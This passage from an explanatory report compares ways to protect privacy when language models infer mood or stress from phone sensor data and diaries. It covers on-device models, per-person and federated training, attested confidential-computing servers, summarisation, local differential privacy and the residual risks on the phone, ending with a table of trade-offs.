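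For sensor data alone, then, a team that ran its own model would have lost nothing by keeping the records away from OpenAI. It would still have had to protect the records from its own IT staff and keep participants' data separate on its server. The finding doesn't extend to diaries, since PULSE's hosted model, when given tools and diary text, beat the small local classifier.

It doesn't settle the matter for current models either, because GPT-4.1 is now old. Ji and colleagues used part of the same Dartmouth dataset with GPT-5.4, but for a different task. No published test appears to compare a model running on a phone with a current hosted model on the same sensing records.

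### Speed, memory and battery on real phones

Soyebo, Donawa and colleagues (2026) ran models on iPhones and iPads in *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction*. They used PMData, a public dataset in which 16 people wore a Fitbit for five months and rated how they felt. Each model used up to a month of a person's data to estimate their stress that day on a scale from 1 to 5. The smallest model, a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, took up 0.33 GB of storage and responded in under half a second. The largest, IBM's Granite with 2 billion parameters, took up 1.33 GB and needed up to 3.2 seconds.

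With summarised data, the smallest model was wrong by about half a point on average, close to the 0.50 of the best conventional classifiers trained on the dataset. But Soyebo and colleagues told the model in the prompt that 3 is normal, and they don't report the error from always predicting 3. If most people's stress was near 3 on most days, always predicting 3 might do about as well as the model.

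*HealthSLM-Bench* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested nine small models on PMData and two other datasets. After further training, some models gave only the most common answers on anxiety, sleep quality and activity, and balancing the training data didn't help. The paper overstates one result. It counts fatigue as a success for the small models after training, but they averaged 46.1% accuracy on it, against 52.4% for the larger models.

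On-device models look better against hosted models on GLOBEM's depression scores. With examples in the prompt, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had an average error of 0.56, while GPT-4's best was 0.60. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the team's phone tests measured speed and memory on ten records, not accuracy.

In those phone tests, model size quickly became a problem. On an iPhone 15 Pro Max, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) took 1.8 seconds per answer, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) took 7.6 seconds and Llama 2 (7 billion) took 57 seconds. Memory use was 5.2, 6.5 and 7.2 GB on a phone with 8 GB. The memory figures probably include the phone's other software, since a compressed TinyLlama needs well under 1 GB.

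Neither team measured battery use. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of language models on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra, warns that an accurate model can still be impractical if it drains the battery or overheats the phone. For one short prompt a day, the drain should be trivial. If the phone draws ten watts while the model runs, half a second uses 5 of the roughly 50,000 joules in a full battery.

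A system like PULSE would be much harder to run on a phone, because PULSE processed about 88,000 tokens per prediction. At the speeds in the iPhone test, TinyLlama would take nearly three minutes to process that many. Phi-3-mini would take 13 minutes and use about a seventh of the battery. Neither model accepts prompts as long as those PULSE sent, so the app would also have to shorten the prompts.

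### A model that learns from one person

Conventional models can also be private if each one is trained only on its owner's data. *From Detection to Forecasting*, a study by Gala, Sprigler and colleagues led from North Carolina State University, tested this approach on 121 of the Dartmouth students. Every week, each student's model forecast which of the four severity levels that student would report next.

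The best design was a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on numbers instead of text. Its forecasts were right 74.4% of the time on average. The best model trained on other students' pooled data was right 77.7% of the time, so the more private approach got about three more forecasts wrong in every hundred. Always forecasting "normal" would have been right about 63% of the time.

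Individual students' results ranged from 39.5% to 100%. Forecasts were worse for students whose scores varied more (a correlation of -0.89), so the method works best for people whose mood barely changes, who need a forecast least. Gala and colleagues don't break down the one-person results by severity, but the models trained on pooled data missed most severe cases. The best pooled model caught 32% of them, and the pooled version of the same small transformer caught 3%.

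Gala and colleagues describe the one-person result as a lower bound for on-device use. That bound applies only to people with long histories, because the team kept only students with at least 160 weekly records (about three years) and began scoring the transformer after a 15-week warm-up. A new user would probably get worse forecasts for months. The model also learns from questionnaire answers, so the student has to keep filling in the forms that phone sensing was meant to replace.

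Federated learning is a compromise between private and pooled training. Each phone trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model, which a server combines. In a University of Bristol doctoral thesis, *Privacy-Preserving AI for Mental Wellbeing Monitoring*, Martis reports results competitive with pooled training on several sensing datasets, even when some phones dropped out. The changes can still reveal something about the phone's data, so the server needs protecting as well.

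### Confidential computing, step by step

When a task needs a model too large for a phone, confidential computing offers a way to use a server without letting its operator read the data. Apple announced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google introduced its own, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. If Dana's diary entry went through such a system, the steps would be roughly these:

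1. Her phone asks the server to prove which software it is running. The server's hardware computes a fingerprint of the loaded software and signs it with a built-in key, a process called remote attestation. If the fingerprint isn't on the list of approved versions, the phone sends nothing.
2. The phone encrypts the entry so that only a server that passed the check can open it. The machines that route the request handle only scrambled text.
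3. The server decrypts the entry inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the rest of the machine, including its administrators, can't read.
4. If the model is spread over several machines, they check each other's software in the same way before passing data on.
5. The server encrypts the answer for Dana's phone and then deletes the entry, provided that its software does what the company promises.

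Google's design follows this pattern closely. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, attestation and encryption connect the person's device to the sealed servers. InfoQ (2025) reports that AMD-based hardware isolates work on both the ordinary processors and the TPUs, the Google chips that run the model. In its technical brief, however, Google describes the TPU side as its own hardened platform, with properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (a trusted execution environment). The part of the system that reads the diary therefore relies on hardware that Google designed. Google says that administrators can't access the workloads.

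Apple also uses its own chips in its servers. It says that the servers keep no user data after answering a request, and that it publishes their software so outside researchers can inspect it. An iPhone sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log.

This is a firmer basis for trust than zero data retention, which is a contractual promise that a customer can't easily check. But attestation shows only which program is running, not whether it is harmless. Dana would still have to trust the hardware, the people who reviewed the program, and the software on her phone that does the checking, which comes from the same company. Researchers have broken into sealed environments of this kind, often with physical access to the machine, which the operator always has. TechInformed reports that an external auditor validated Google's initial design, which is useful evidence but doesn't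 cover every later version.

Neither system was open to a study's own software at launch. Google first used its system for features on its Pixel phones, such as suggestions and summaries of recordings. A research team that wants similar protection can rent sealed hardware from a cloud company and run an open-weight model on it, but has to set up the attestation checks itself. Sealing the server shouldn't change the model's accuracy.

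### Summaries in place of raw events

Summarising on the phone is the easiest way to send less, and for sensor data it may also improve accuracy. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, the language models did best with weekly averages of five broad categories, such as sleep and social time, and worse with 35 separate measures for every day. Soyebo and colleagues replaced lists of daily values with the average, spread, lowest and highest value of each measure. For a month of sensor data and self-ratings, this cut the prompt from 1,161 tokens to 461 and lowered the average error of all three models, in one case from 0.58 to 0.48. Removing diary text, however, made PULSE less accurate.

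A team can also leave out the most identifying sensors. In *Depressive Behavior Detection Using Sensor Signal Data*, Yuan, Garcia and colleagues trained nine models to detect depression risk among 48 Dartmouth students, with and without GPS, Bluetooth and Wi-Fi data. Without those data, the five deep-learning models lost at most 0.02 on the F1 score, and one lost nothing. The simpler models' scores changed much more, with one falling from 0.883 to 0.308 and another rising from 0.750 to 0.883.

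Those swings probably come from a tiny test group. Scores such as 0.875 and 0.889 equal seven out of eight and eight out of nine, which suggests that the team tested on eight or nine students. If so, one student could change a score by more than 0.1. Yuan and colleagues also built a model that gives less weight to sensors with a high privacy cost, but it still takes in the location data, so whoever runs the model receives that data.

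*From Coordinates to Context* (2025) proposes recognising stress from descriptions of places instead of coordinates. "Library" is safer to send than coordinates, but "oncology clinic" reveals more to a reader than coordinates would.

### Adding noise

The phone can add random errors to each figure before sending it, instead of removing detail. *Towards Confidential and Efficient LLM Inference with Dual Privacy Protection* (2025) describes this method, called local differential privacy, as a defence against untrusted data collectors. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Any figure the collector receives is at most e^ε times as likely under one true value as under another, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy.

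The table applies this to Dana's 21.3 hours at home. It uses the standard Laplace method, in which the average error equals the range of possible values (here 24 hours) divided by ε. The last column comes from a separate experiment in *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025), which tested conventional classifiers on noisy data from health devices.

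| ε | Most that the received figure can favour one true value over another | Average error in Dana's hours at home | Accuracy of a random forest in the health-device experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 48 hours | 57.6% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 12 hours | Above 79% |
| 10 | 22,000 times | 2.4 hours | 83.2% |

The classifiers in that experiment were about 85% accurate without noise, so moderate noise lowered their accuracy by only a few points. This is probably because random errors partly cancel out over many records. Errors can't cancel out this way in a prompt about one person, and an error of 12 hours makes "time at home" useless. At ε = 10 the figure is usable again, but the privacy guarantee is almost meaningless. Sending the same measure every day weakens the guarantee further because the ε values add up, so two weeks at ε = 2 per day gives a total of 28.

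Adding noise therefore works much better for statistics about many people than for health inference about one person. It is also hard to do with diary text. The equivalent there is swapping or deleting words, which has the same weaknesses as redaction.

### Risks that remain on the phone

Keeping the data on Dana's phone prevents the provider from reading them, but makes the phone more valuable to a thief because it would hold weeks of diary entries and mood estimates. The phone's encryption protects them well if the phone is locked and the thief doesn't know the passcode. An automatic backup could still copy the app's files to Apple or Google unless the developer prevents it. An app can limit the damage by deleting old entries once it has summarised them.

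A partner or parent who knows the passcode is harder to guard against. An on-device model may increase this risk by turning vague diary entries into a plain label that anyone holding the phone can read. A separate app lock would help, as would keeping results out of notifications.

An app with an on-device model can still send the model's results elsewhere. It could estimate Dana's mood locally and then upload the single word "worsened" to its maker's server or to a tracker, and that word may be the most sensitive thing the app holds. Researchers can at least look for such uploads because they leave the phone, unlike transfers from one company's server to another's.

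None of these methods corrects a wrong inference. If a model on Dana's phone wrongly infers that she is worse, it helps that no company stores the error, but no clinician or researcher can question it either. Missed cases may be more dangerous, given how often models in these studies defaulted to "normal". Someone in serious difficulty could be wrongly reassured without anyone else seeing the answer.

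The table lists the options. Its accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can be compared only within a row, except that the self-hosted model and the trained network can be compared with each other because they were evaluated on the same test.

| Option | Who can read the data | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, full prompt | The study team and the provider | A fee per request | PULSE: 0.725 with the diary, against 0.664 for a small local classifier |
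| Hosted model, summaries only | The same, but without routes or diary text | A smaller fee | No loss in sensor tests; PULSE fell to 0.637 without the current diary entry |
| Hosted model, noisy figures | The same, but with blurred figures | Little extra computing | 57.6% with strong noise and 83.2% with weak noise, against about 85% without |
| Sealed server | The study team; not the operator, if the hardware and software work as promised | Special hardware and attestation checks | Same as the model it runs |
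| Self-hosted language model | The study team and its IT staff | A server graphics card and someone to maintain it | 0.44, the same as hosted GPT-4.1 |
| Trained network on the team's machine | The study team and its IT staff | Thousands of labelled records | 0.58 |
| Small language model on the phone | Anyone who can unlock the phone, and the app's maker if the app uploads | 0.3 to 1.3 GB of storage and up to 3.2 seconds per answer; battery use unmeasured | Off by about half a point on a five-point stress scale with the best models |
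| One-person model on the phone | The same as for a small language model on the phone | Months of weekly questionnaires | 74.4%, against 77.7% with pooled data |
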